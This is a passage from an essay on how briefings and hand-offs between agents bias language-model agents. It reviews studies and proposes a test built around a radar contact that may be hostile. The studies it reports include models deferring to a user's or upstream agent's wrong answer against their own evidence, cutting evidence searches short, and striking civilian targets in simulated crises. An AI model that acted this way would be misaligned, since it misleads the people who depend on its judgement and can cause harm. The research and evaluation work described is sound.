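A briefing can also bias an agent's choice of which evidence to check. An agent that expects an attack might first check whether the contact is flying towards the ship. It probably is, but that shouldn't change the agent's estimate, because airliners on this route fly towards the ship as often as attacking aircraft do. An airline timetable could settle whether the contact is an airliner, but an agent that never opens it will stay at the officer's 60 percent estimate without having misread anything.

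*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason used in 1960 to study how models choose their tests. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to discover it. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would hear "yes" despite being wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it would also get a "yes" without fitting their guess.

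In the version for language models, each of 80 games began with a triple that fitted four different rules. The model then had up to 45 rounds to guess the rule, propose a triple and learn whether it fitted. The researchers counted how many proposals contradicted the model's current guess and how many agreed with it. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, and report the results as 11 models.

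All 11 models mostly proposed triples that fit their guess about the rule. Only 12 to 42 percent of their proposals contradicted it, and they found the rule in 6 to 73 percent of games. Models that tried more contradictory triples generally solved more games, and prompts that encouraged such tests usually helped. But other things evidently mattered too, because when Qwen3-32B used extended reasoning, its success rate rose from 33 to 41 percent while its share of contradictory tests fell from 33 to 12 percent.

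An example that fits a model's guess can still refute it. If the model guesses "increasing numbers" and the real rule is "increasing even numbers", proposing 1, 3, 5 will get a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this, but most of their hidden rules were broad, which makes such refutations less likely. The models were also testing their own guesses, so the game can't show whether a briefing would have changed how they searched.

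Models can also stop looking for evidence too early. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds: a first appointment, tests in hospital, and a final stage with genetic results and the full treatment history. In every round, the model requested one piece of information at a time until it decided to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

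The models obtained 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the third. Several requested just one or two items in that round and did not read genetic results that were important for choosing a treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 percent overall, and the average was 56.3 percent. Models that obtained more of the information scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. More capable models may make better requests and also have more medical knowledge, so the correlation does not show how much extra requests would have helped.

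The evidence that early diagnoses misled the models is weaker. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66 percent were still not fully right at the end. Braitsch and colleagues say that errors persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct diagnoses, but by their own figures 49 percent of the correct first-round diagnoses survived. Most of the rest were too imprecise for the last round, which required the exact subtype of the disease.

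*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) reports a similar problem in investigations of accidents and technical failures. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the official cause in 84 percent of cases, but it also closed 17 of 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined.

None of these three experiments compared runs with and without a briefing. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, made that comparison in 200 small invented worlds. Each world had its own set of short documents, some supporting the correct answer to a question and others a wrong one. The agent could search or open a document eight times in total. In some runs the user suggested the wrong answer, said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. The table shows the change this message caused, in percentage points.

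| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which the search found contrary evidence | Runs in which the agent opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |

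The user's wrong guess affected the models at different stages. Sol usually failed to find the contrary evidence. It opened that evidence in 66 of its 200 runs with the wrong guess, and it didn't give the user's answer in any of those 66. Qwen3-Next often found the evidence but didn't open it. MiniMax usually opened it, but then gave the user's wrong answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent when the user had suggested nothing. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on accuracy in Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Sonnet 4.6.

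Luna's searches included the suggested name 79 percent of the time, up from 14 percent. Because the search tool matched keywords, it returned documents containing that name, and most of those supported the wrong answer. Luna may have been biased toward confirming evidence, or it may have looked up the name because the user asked it to check that name. Either way, it often did not see the documents that would have corrected it.

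The agents were also more sensitive to which document came first when they had to search. In a separate test with only three tool calls, Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of results. With the misleading document on top, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full, with no need to search, only Qwen3-Next showed a clear effect. This is the opposite of what one would hope for from agents that gather their own evidence, though the two conditions differed in more than the need to search.

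A biased search can also mislead whoever reads the agent's report. Suppose there are three independent checks for the radar contact, and each gives a suspicious result for two in three attackers and one in three airliners. A suspicious result from a single check has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability of an attack from 60 to 75 percent. But suppose an agent expecting an attack runs the checks in turn, stops at the first suspicious result and reports only that one. It would find a suspicious result for 96 percent of attackers and 70 percent of airliners, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.37 and the probability of an attack rises only to 67 percent. The reader cannot know this unless the agent also lists the checks that found nothing suspicious.

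## Passing a judgement from one agent to the next

The reader of an agent's report is often another agent. In a sequential pipeline, each agent does part of the work and passes its result to the next in a hand-off, so its verdict becomes part of the next agent's briefing. For the radar contact, one agent might turn the officer's briefing into an assessment, another might compare that assessment with the track, and a third might write a recommendation for the captain.

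One expectation is that mistakes accumulate in such a pipeline. If three agents are each right 95 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the pipeline is right 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks between agents, treats this calculation only as a rough guide because the calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Later agents build on what they receive, so an early mistake can grow. The opposite expectation is that each new agent reviews the message afresh, benefiting from it when it is correct and falling back on its own evidence when it is wrong.

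### Accumulation or correction?

Either can happen, depending on two rates. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, compares answers to the same tasks before and after an extra step:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × helpful flip rate − p × harmful flip rate

Here p is the accuracy before the step, the helpful rate is the share of wrong answers that the step corrects, and the harmful rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If p is 75 percent, the helpful rate has to be more than three times the harmful rate for the step to be worth taking. At 95 percent, it has to be more than 19 times as high. A reviewer with the same two rates can therefore improve a poor agent's work but damage a good agent's work.

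Reitich gave two small models 500 arithmetic problems. Given a solution by Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its own wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent. Given a solution by Llama, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. Mistral's gain came mostly from following a better model, since Llama alone scored 83.8 percent.

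Mistakes survive easily when later agents have nothing to check them against. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline of four agents that reported on company accounts. Only the first agent saw the source documents, and the researchers altered 346 figures in its output. GPT-4o, looking for suspicious claims without the documents, spotted 72.0 percent of the false figures in the first agent's output but only 50.9 percent in the last agent's. Along the way, a wrong cost might have become a percentage increase and then a sentence about cost pressures. In a second experiment with a different model, 60.7 percent of the false figures survived to the final report. The pipeline is a good model of an agent that receives the judgement "hostile" without the radar track, but not of one that can look at the track.

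The final answer alone doesn't show whether agents ignored a mistake or adopted it and later corrected it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how each agent responded to altered input and combined these measurements to predict how strongly the whole system would respond. Across test conditions, the predictions tracked the measured responses closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression.

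### When a wrong message replaces a right answer

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a hand-off in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to check the message. GPT-4o mini first drafted an answer with its reasoning. Five receiving models then answered the same question, using passages of text or a description of a database. The 750 tasks came from five benchmarks: one on writing database queries, three on questions that combine facts from several passages, and one on reading comprehension. The researchers kept the evidence the same and either hid the draft, showed it, or rewrote it to reach the opposite conclusion.

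They counted a task as one the receiver could solve alone if it was right in at least two of three runs without the draft. This was true of 2,667 of the 3,750 combinations of model and task. Showing the draft made 297 of these answers (11.1 percent) wrong. The worst result was for Kimi K2.6 on database queries, where 24 of 75 right answers (32 percent) became wrong.

These rates understate the effect of a wrong draft, because they include tasks where the draft was right. In a separate test on HotpotQA, one of the question sets, wrong drafts flipped 27 percent of GPT-4o mini's right answers, 16 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's and 4 percent of Kimi's. In 77 of the 82 flips that Gong and colleagues examined, the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the draft. If the drafts had merely confused the receiver, its errors should have been more varied.

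The drafts also corrected some wrong answers. The table adds up the flips on four of the benchmarks, with 630 tasks for each model.

| Receiving model | Right without the draft | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 361 | 43 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 388 | 50 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 | 76 | 27 |
| GLM-5 | 483 | 54 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 497 | 51 | 17 |

All five models lost between 10 and 17 percent of their right answers. The two weakest gained more right answers than they lost, while the other three had about three to five times as many harmful flips as helpful ones. Those three were taking advice from a weaker model, as Llama was with Mistral's solutions. On HotpotQA, Qwen alone was right 90 percent of the time and the drafts were right half the time. The drafts caused 15 harmful flips and no helpful ones. A receiver that knew both accuracy rates should almost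 never have deferred to the draft, but the prompt did not include the sender's. On the reading comprehension tasks, which the table leaves out, 82 percent of the drafts were right, and they raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 64 to 87 percent.

The researchers rewrote the drafts to test whether the receiver was following the conclusion. In all 11 combinations of model and question set they tried, accuracy fell when they turned a right conclusion wrong and rose when they did the reverse. But the rewriting also changed much of the reasoning, so in a stricter version they altered only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. On one question set, this flipped 12 of 48 right answers by GPT-4o mini and 13 of 51 by DeepSeek, even though the rest of the draft still supported the right answer. On database queries, it flipped one of 113 answers across three models.

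In some explanations, the model notices a problem with the draft but defers to it anyway. When asked which of two directors was from the United States, DeepSeek noted that the draft "oddly picks Wayne Wang", who was born in Hong Kong, over a man born in Connecticut, but still chose Wang "for consistency". In other explanations, the model misreads the evidence. DeepSeek was asked when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa, and the evidence listed wins in 2005 and 2010. On its own, it answered 2010. After reading a draft that said 2005, it called the 2005 win the most recent and left out the later one. Two annotators agreed that nearly all of 60 such explanations by DeepSeek and Kimi cited relevant evidence, but they could not reliably separate those that noticed the conflict from those that argued it away. It is therefore unclear how common deference and misreading each were.

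An agent can change its answer just by trying again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), agents that reconsidered without seeing other agents' answers changed their own in 1,923 of 5,200 cases. Gong and colleagues therefore ran a control in which the receiver reviewed its answer with either the draft or an empty placeholder. On HotpotQA questions where the draft was wrong, GPT-4o mini answered 34 correctly only with the placeholder and five correctly only with the draft. Scoring could also have exaggerated the harm if the draft had changed only the format of an answer. More lenient scoring of yes-or-no answers reduced the number of flips but did not eliminate them.

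### Does it matter who sent the message?

A receiver might defer to a draft because it thinks a colleague wrote it. To test this, Gong and colleagues attributed the same wrong drafts to a teammate, to an "unverified tool" or to nobody. The table shows how many correct HotpotQA answers became wrong in each case.

| Receiving model | No draft | Teammate | Unverified tool | No source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
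| GPT-4o mini, 64 answers | 1 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, 64 answers | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6, 70 answers | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The source made no detectable difference, although a test this small could miss a modest one. This seems to contradict Brown and colleagues, whose judging agent responded much more to a note from an expert than to one from an earlier AI judge.

The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Brown's note gave a verdict without reasons, so the judge had little to go on besides its source, whereas Gong's draft included an argument. None of Gong's labels attributed the draft to an authoritative source, and the most similar labels in Brown's test, an automated checker and no source, had effects only 8 percentage points apart. Brown and colleagues also counted how many kinds of error the judge marked, which can reveal smaller shifts than counting flipped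 answers. The experiments also used different models. Still, the label "unverified tool" should have reduced trust in the draft but didn't.

A source's stated reliability may matter more than its status. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) labelled arguments as coming from a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They measured how the label changed the odds that a model would prefer that person's answer to its own earlier one. The last column shows the effect of labelling another agent's text as the model's own.

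| Model | Professor instead of ordinary person | Strong record instead of poor | Labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Odds × 1.1 | Odds × 1.8 | Odds × 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Odds × 1.0 | Odds × 2.4 | Odds × 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Odds × 2.2 | Odds × 6.7 | Odds × 3.7 |

It is sensible to give more weight to a judgement from a source with a better record. All three models also gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to an author with no description. It is harder to defend giving the same words more weight because they are presented as the model's own.

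Even meaningless group labels can change how often models adopt a wrong answer from others. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to it in 13.3 percent of trials without labels, 16.4 percent when everyone belonged to "Group Blue", and 4.2 percent when the others belonged to "Group Green". When the models reasoned step by step, the rates were 6.7, 8.0 and 4.8 percent.

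These results would be consistent if labels mattered most when the receiver had little else to judge by. Researchers could test this directly by attaching the labels "expert" and "teammate" to a verdict given alone and to the same verdict given with a full argument.

### A biased judgement in a chain of three

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) followed one biased judgement through two hand-offs. Their 32 cases were campaigns in 2025 to recall Taiwanese politicians, or vote them out before their terms ended. In each case, three agents in turn rated whether the politician should be recalled, from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The agents used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in various combinations. All three agents received the same background from Wikipedia and official Facebook pages, but only the first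 also saw ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall. Each agent passed on its stance, confidence and a short written reason.

The comments raised the first agent's stance by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, compared with the same chain without them. The scale had seven points, so the first shift was about half a point. More than half of that shift had disappeared by the third agent, but the decline was slowing. The experiment does not show whether a longer chain would remove the rest. Comments against recall had a smaller effect that also faded less, shifting the three stances by −0.066, −0.058 and −0.047.

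The influence faded because some receivers moved back towards the judgement they would have made from the background alone. The stance they received differed from that judgement in 366 of 576 hand-offs. Receivers changed the stance in 42 percent of these, and on average they moved about a quarter of the way back. Although the average falls smoothly, receivers kept the stance they were sent in the other 58 percent. A receiver copied the stance 76 percent of the time if the same model had sent it, and 53 percent if a different model had.

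Most of the influence came from the written reasons. With the full message, the later agents' stances were on average 0.097 higher than their judgements from the background alone. The difference was 0.067 with only the written reason and 0.021 with only the stance and confidence. Batra and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen, which responded about twice as strongly to another agent's reasoning alone as to the answer alone. But a written reason can also reveal the sender's opinion, so neither result isolates the effect of the argument itself.

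Someone reading the agents' reasons would have struggled to detect the influence of the comments. GPT-4.1 checked each reason for claims taken from the comments and found one in only 4.9 percent. The agents whose reasons repeated none of these claims still moved by 0.147, and their reasons were more negative in tone. The comments may have led agents to select different facts from the official background, but the check would not have detected this because it excluded anything an agent could have taken from that background.

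Whether a politician should be recalled has no agreed correct answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. A receiver that moved back towards its own judgement did not necessarily become more accurate. Each receiver was also prompted to treat the earlier judgement as a reference and form its own, which may have made the influence fade faster than it would in an ordinary pipeline.

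### The contact in a chain of agents

Suppose the officer's briefing is false and the contact is an airliner. The first agent misreads the climbing track as balanced evidence and reports the officer's estimate of 60 percent, when the climb should have lowered it to 27 percent.

If the next agent receives only this report, it can't find the mistake. If it also receives the track and knows that the 60 percent comes only from the officer, it can apply the climb itself and reach 27 percent. This corrects the misreading even though the second agent accepts the officer's odds, because the climb is strong enough evidence to outweigh them.

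The second agent needs to know what the first has already taken into account. If the first agent reads the climb correctly and reports 27 percent, a second agent that applies the same climb again reaches 9 percent. Counting an observation more than once can also strengthen a false briefing. If three agents misread one balanced track as favouring an attack by 3 to 1, and each starts from the previous agent's figure, the probability rises to 98 percent, just as it would after three separate misread observations.

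A false briefing is also likely to persist if the first agent turns it into a plausible argument. The agent might truthfully write that the contact is approaching steadily from an airfield used by fighters and is not answering the radio. The next agent would not learn that the officer's word "hostile" had influenced the first agent's choice of facts, or that the first agent had left out the climb. A different model with its own access to the track has a better chance of noticing, although Gong's receivers had all the evidence they needed and sometimes still deferred.

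Weakening the previous agent's message does not always help. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent had correctly found a condition that had to be met before anyone acted, but summaries and plans repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the next agent could set aside. For example, an agent might report that no one may fire until someone has confirmed the altitude, and the summary might keep the fact that the altitude is unconfirmed but drop the requirement to wait.

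Agreement at the end of a chain can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Batra and colleagues studied this in debates, where three agents repeatedly read one another's answers, and estimated how many independent opinions the three were worth:

effective number of opinions = 3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

Here r is the correlation between agents in whether they answer the same questions correctly. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 opinions after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. After three rounds, the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer was also 3 to 7 percentage points higher with debate than with reconsidering alone.

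As with the copied intelligence summary, the agreement of three such agents should move the captain little more than a single agent's report would.

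## How to test for the effect, with the hostile contact as the example

Researchers have tested language models in several kinds of military simulation, but no published experiment seems to have given a model an ambiguous track and varied whether a briefing called it hostile or friendly. Armed forces or their suppliers may have run such a test without publishing it.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 controlled six countries for 14 turns. The models chose from 30 actions, including strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini struck at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its simulations, and Llama in 66.7 percent. Each target was named in the list of actions, so these strikes were not identification errors, and the experiment does not measure how well the models would identify a target.

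*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of a briefing. It gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve documents about invented crises and asked for the analysis that a military staff writes before it plans an operation. The scoring penalised specific mistakes, such as treating a moderately confident judgement about who was responsible as a confirmed fact. The models made about 26 percent of the mistakes classed as detrimental and 28 percent of those classed as critically detrimental. Those figures cover mistakes of every kind, so they don't show how often a model turned "probably hostile" into "hostile".

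*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) presents an argument rather than an experiment. In one hypothetical example, an agent writes a description of the situation ("we are now tracking trucks in an off-grid area") and passes it to other components, which use it to reconcile conflicting speed readings. In another, an agent receives new radar data from a quiet sector, retrieves a record of a similar pattern that preceded an ambush, and raises its threat assessment. In both examples, the briefing comes from the system itself, not from an officer. A test should therefore deliver the briefing the way the real pipeline would, which may be through a stored memory or a hand-off between components.

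The closest to a direct test is a simulated air defence. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) had language models direct four defenders against four intruders, with a bird and two civilian drones among them. The models received each contact's position, velocity and picture. In some runs, the pictures showed the intruders as drones built from stuffed birds. In those runs, GPT-6.1 Sol, which bid for targets on behalf of each defender, ruled out pursuing the disguised intruders in 59 percent of its answers. That share fell to zero after the researchers added one sentence to the prompt warning that some intruders might be disguised as birds. But the share of answers that ruled out pursuing real birds also fell, from 100 to 23 percent.

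The warning was true, and lowering the decision threshold was a sensible response to it. When the same model acted as a commander who assigned all the defenders, the warning cut the share of disguised intruders it left alone from 61 to 25 percent, and the model still left every real bird alone. In that role, the briefing seems to have made the model better at telling intruders from birds. These results come from only five starting positions, and the researchers never asked the models to identify the contacts. A model that left an intruder alone may have misclassified it as a bird, or may have calculated that no defender could reach it in time.

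### Tracks with known likelihood ratios

A test of the hostile contact needs tracks whose likelihood ratios the experimenter knows. A simulator can provide them if it first picks an attacker or an airliner, each half the time, and then generates the flight. Suppose the simulated aircraft fly as follows:

| Track | Attackers | Airliners | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descends towards the ship, off the air route | 40% | 10% | 4 |
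| Flies level towards the ship | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Climbs along the civil air route | 10% | 40% | 1/4 |

Some conventional programs work in the opposite direction, using behaviour to decide whether a target is hostile. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) classifies a military aircraft with attacking behaviour as hostile, and an airliner with the same behaviour as suspicious. Rules like these can suggest realistic manoeuvres, but they should not supply the correct answers for this test, because the way an aircraft flew would then be part of the definition of "hostile" instead of evidence for it.

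Everything else about the tracks has to be equally likely for both kinds of aircraft. If the simulated attackers flew 50 knots faster on average, a fast level track would be evidence of an attacker, and a system that used this clue correctly would look biased. The prompt should give altitude, speed and position as numbers at regular intervals, so that nobody can dispute whether the aircraft is climbing.

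The prompt should also state that half of all contacts are attackers. One version of the test should include the percentages from the table, so that a wrong answer cannot come from different assumptions about how attackers fly. A second version should leave them out, because a real system has to estimate them itself. In that version, the experimenter mainly compares the system's answers with its answers in the baseline run.

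### Four briefings and a source with a record

The system receives each track with a briefing that the contact is hostile, a briefing that it is civilian, a neutral text of the same length, or no added text. The neutral text, which could describe the ship's maintenance schedule, is the main comparison for the two briefings, because extra text alone can change a model's answers.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests from pairs of prompts that differed only in the part designed to cause a bias. They sent the two prompts to the model in separate calls so one answer could not influence the other. In their anchoring test, though, the biased prompt had an extra question that the other prompt lacked. Adding a neutral text to the other prompt would fill that gap.

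The briefing also needs a source with a stated record, as in "An analyst who is right 60 percent of the time has assessed this contact as hostile". If the analyst is equally reliable about attackers and airliners, a record of 60 percent gives the assessment a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a record of 90 percent gives it a ratio of 9. Bayes' rule then determines the correct probability of an attack:

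| Track | Neutral text or none | "Hostile", 60% source | "Hostile", 90% source | "Civilian", 60% source | "Civilian", 90% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descending | 80% | 86% | 97% | 73% | 31% |
| Level | 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Climbing | 20% | 27% | 69% | 14% | 3% |

On the climbing track, a system that is told "hostile" should still answer "civilian" if the analyst is right 60 percent of the time, but should change its answer if he is right 90 percent of the time.

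An analyst who is right only half the time would be a useful addition to the test. His word has a likelihood ratio of 1, so any movement towards it is a mistake. The drawback is that a system might reasonably doubt that a navy would pass on such an analyst's views.

### Four questions about each track

The experimenter can separate misreading from deference by asking four questions:

1. Is the aircraft climbing, descending or flying level?
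2. What percentage of attackers would fly like this, and what percentage of airliners?
3. How probable is it that this aircraft is an attacker?
4. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, is the verdict "hostile" or "civilian"?

The next table shows how five systems might assess the climbing track after an analyst who has been right 60 percent of the time calls it hostile.

| What the system does | Description | Attackers and airliners that would fly like this | Probability of an attack | Verdict |
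|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | Climbing | 10% and 40% | 27% | "Civilian" |
| Misdescribes the track | Descending | 40% and 10% | 86% | "Hostile" |
| Gives the climb no weight | Climbing | 25% and 25% | 60% | "Hostile" |
| Trusts the analyst too much | Climbing | 10% and 40% | 69% | "Hostile" |
| Defers in the verdict only | Climbing | 10% and 40% | 27% | "Hostile" |

Four of these systems give the same wrong verdict for different reasons, so each would need a different repair. The question about percentages is useful only in the version of the test that leaves them out of the prompt, because otherwise the system can copy them.

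Each question should go into a fresh copy of the prompt, because answering one can change the answer to the next, as Sadhu and colleagues found. However, a description and a verdict from separate calls may disagree by chance, so the experimenter has to compare rates over many tracks and can't diagnose a single answer. Half of the verdict questions should list "civilian" first, in case the system tends to pick the first option.

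Experimenters should count refusals separately from wrong answers. In *MA-Bench*, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs on two of the ten crises, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded the incomplete briefs anyway. Without those nine, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5. The word "hostile" might set off a filter more often than "civilian" does. If the filter stopped 10 percent of the runs with the hostile briefing and the experimenter marked them as wrong, the briefing would appear to lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points even if the system had misjudged nothing.

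### Chance flips and the number of cases

Suppose a system is right in 90 percent of single runs on every track, and its errors are random. An experimenter runs each track once without a briefing, keeps the tracks that the system got right, and runs those again. Ten percent of the "correct" cases will now turn wrong, with no briefing at all. Taking the majority verdict of three runs reduces this to 2.8 percent, the probability that at least two of the three are wrong:

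3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Brown and colleagues used such majorities as their baseline verdicts. A majority helps much less in close cases. If a system is right in only 60 percent of single runs, the majority of three is still wrong 35 percent of the time. A test of ambiguous evidence includes many close cases, so the experimenter should also run a second baseline set to measure how often verdicts change by chance. If 6 percent of correct verdicts turn wrong between the two baseline sets, and 16 percent turn wrong between the baseline and the hostile briefing, then the briefing accounts for about 10 percentage points.

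Counting flips also requires a fixed set of verdicts. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) studied open-ended advice, so it had to score how much pairs of written recommendations differed, which is much less definite than a switch from "civilian" to "hostile".

Even a well-measured flip rate has a margin of error. If 20 of 200 correct verdicts flip, the rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6.6 to 14.9 percent. If 80 of 800 flip, the interval narrows to about 8.1 to 12.3 percent. Net effects are harder to establish. If a briefing produces 20 harmful flips and 10 helpful ones, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten even if both kinds were equally likely.

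Each case must be a different track. Running one track three times gives a steadier verdict on that track, but it still counts as one case. In the air-defence simulation without disguises, GPT-6.1 Sol gave 269 answers about birds when it was bidding for targets, but they came from only five episodes with one bird in each. Five episodes are too few for confidence intervals, so Ullah and colleagues reported these results without them.

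A full test might use 200 tracks of each kind. There would be nine conditions: hostile and civilian briefings from sources with three different records, the neutral text, and two sets of runs with no briefing. With three runs and four questions, that makes

600 tracks × 9 conditions × 3 runs × 4 questions = 64,800 answers

The whole test would cost about $40 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and $300 to $700 with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, if the prompts were about as long as those Ullah and colleagues used. They paid about $105 for 161,000 calls to Flash-Lite, and their accounts imply a price of between half a cent and one cent for each call to Sol.

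### Why the briefings must err in both directions

Someone worried about another *Vincennes* might test only false reports that a contact is hostile. A system that ignores every briefing would get a perfect score on that test. On all 600 tracks, it would be right about 70 percent of the time, because the descending and climbing tracks point to the right answer 80 percent of the time and the level ones 50 percent. A system that made proper use of an analyst with a 90 percent record would be right 90 percent of the time. The test would therefore favour the system that ignores briefings, even though it makes three times as many mistakes.

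Leaving out the civilian briefing causes a similar problem. A system that always answers "civilian" would never be persuaded to attack, and nobody would notice that it also misses every attacker.

An experiment on people has crossed most of these factors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described its source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested.

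In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues interpret the larger figure as aversion to algorithms. They write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the percentages are shares of 516 trials, and the 236 cadets would have had only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The 44.4 percent therefore probably includes many trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

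To avoid this, the experimenter should calculate separate flip rates for verdicts that were right in the baseline run and verdicts that were wrong, as Reitich did. Without a briefing, the evidence on the level tracks favors neither verdict, so a flip there is neither harmful nor helpful in itself. The probability is the more useful answer for those tracks.

Every track gets both a hostile and a civilian briefing, so half of the briefings are false, whatever record the prompt states for the source. This gives plenty of true and false briefings to test, but the raw average would reflect a source that is right half the time. The experimenter has to weight the results to match the source's record. Suppose a system is right on 70 percent of tracks with no briefing, 95 percent with a true briefing and 30 percent with a false one. With a source that is right 90 percent of the time, its overall accuracy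 would be 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 30 = 88.5 percent. If it responded the same way to a source that is right 60 percent of the time, its accuracy would be 69 percent, slightly worse than with no briefing.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the briefing change what the system reports seeing? | Wrong descriptions with the briefing, minus wrong descriptions with the neutral text |
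| Does the track keep its weight? | Odds of an attack for descending tracks ÷ odds for climbing tracks, which should stay at 16 |
| Does the source get the right weight? | Odds with the briefing ÷ odds with the neutral text, which should be 1, 1.5 or 9 for "hostile", depending on the source's record |
| Does the system defer? | Share of verdicts that contradict the system's own probability, compared with the neutral text |
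| Has the threshold moved, or has discrimination changed? | c and d′, calculated separately for each briefing |
| Would the briefing make the pipeline more accurate? | Accuracy, weighted by how often the source is right |

The figures of 16, 1, 1.5 and 9 apply to the version of the test that states the percentages. In the other version, the odds ratio between descending and climbing tracks should be the same as it was with the neutral text. For example, a system might give probabilities of 80 and 20 percent with the neutral text, which are odds of 4 and 1/4 and a ratio of 16. If it gives 97 and 90 percent after a hostile briefing, the odds are about 32 and 9, and the ratio has dropped to 3.6, so the track has much less influence on the answer. This measure would not detect a briefing that made every track look more threatening by the same factor, so the question about percentages is also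 needed.

The Brier score measures the overall quality of the probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with an attack counting as 1 and an airliner as 0. Lower scores are better. On the level tracks, a system that always gives 50 percent scores 0.25, and one that always gives 82 percent scores 0.35. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) used this score for people's predictions of where a ship was heading, but also reported over-reliance and under-reliance on a program's help separately. In one task, the help reduced under-reliance and increased over-reliance, and a single score could have hidden both changes.

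The experimenter should choose one main measure before running the test. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look significant if the briefing has no effect.

### Could a model recognise the test?

A model may respond differently if the case looks like an exercise. Round percentages and an analyst with a published success rate are strong hints, and Ullah and colleagues told the models outright that they were agents in a simulation. A model that has learned to expect trick questions might check the track more carefully than it would in ordinary use, and the test would then understate the effect. It might also recognise a textbook probability problem and solve it correctly, but not apply the same calculation to a real radar log.

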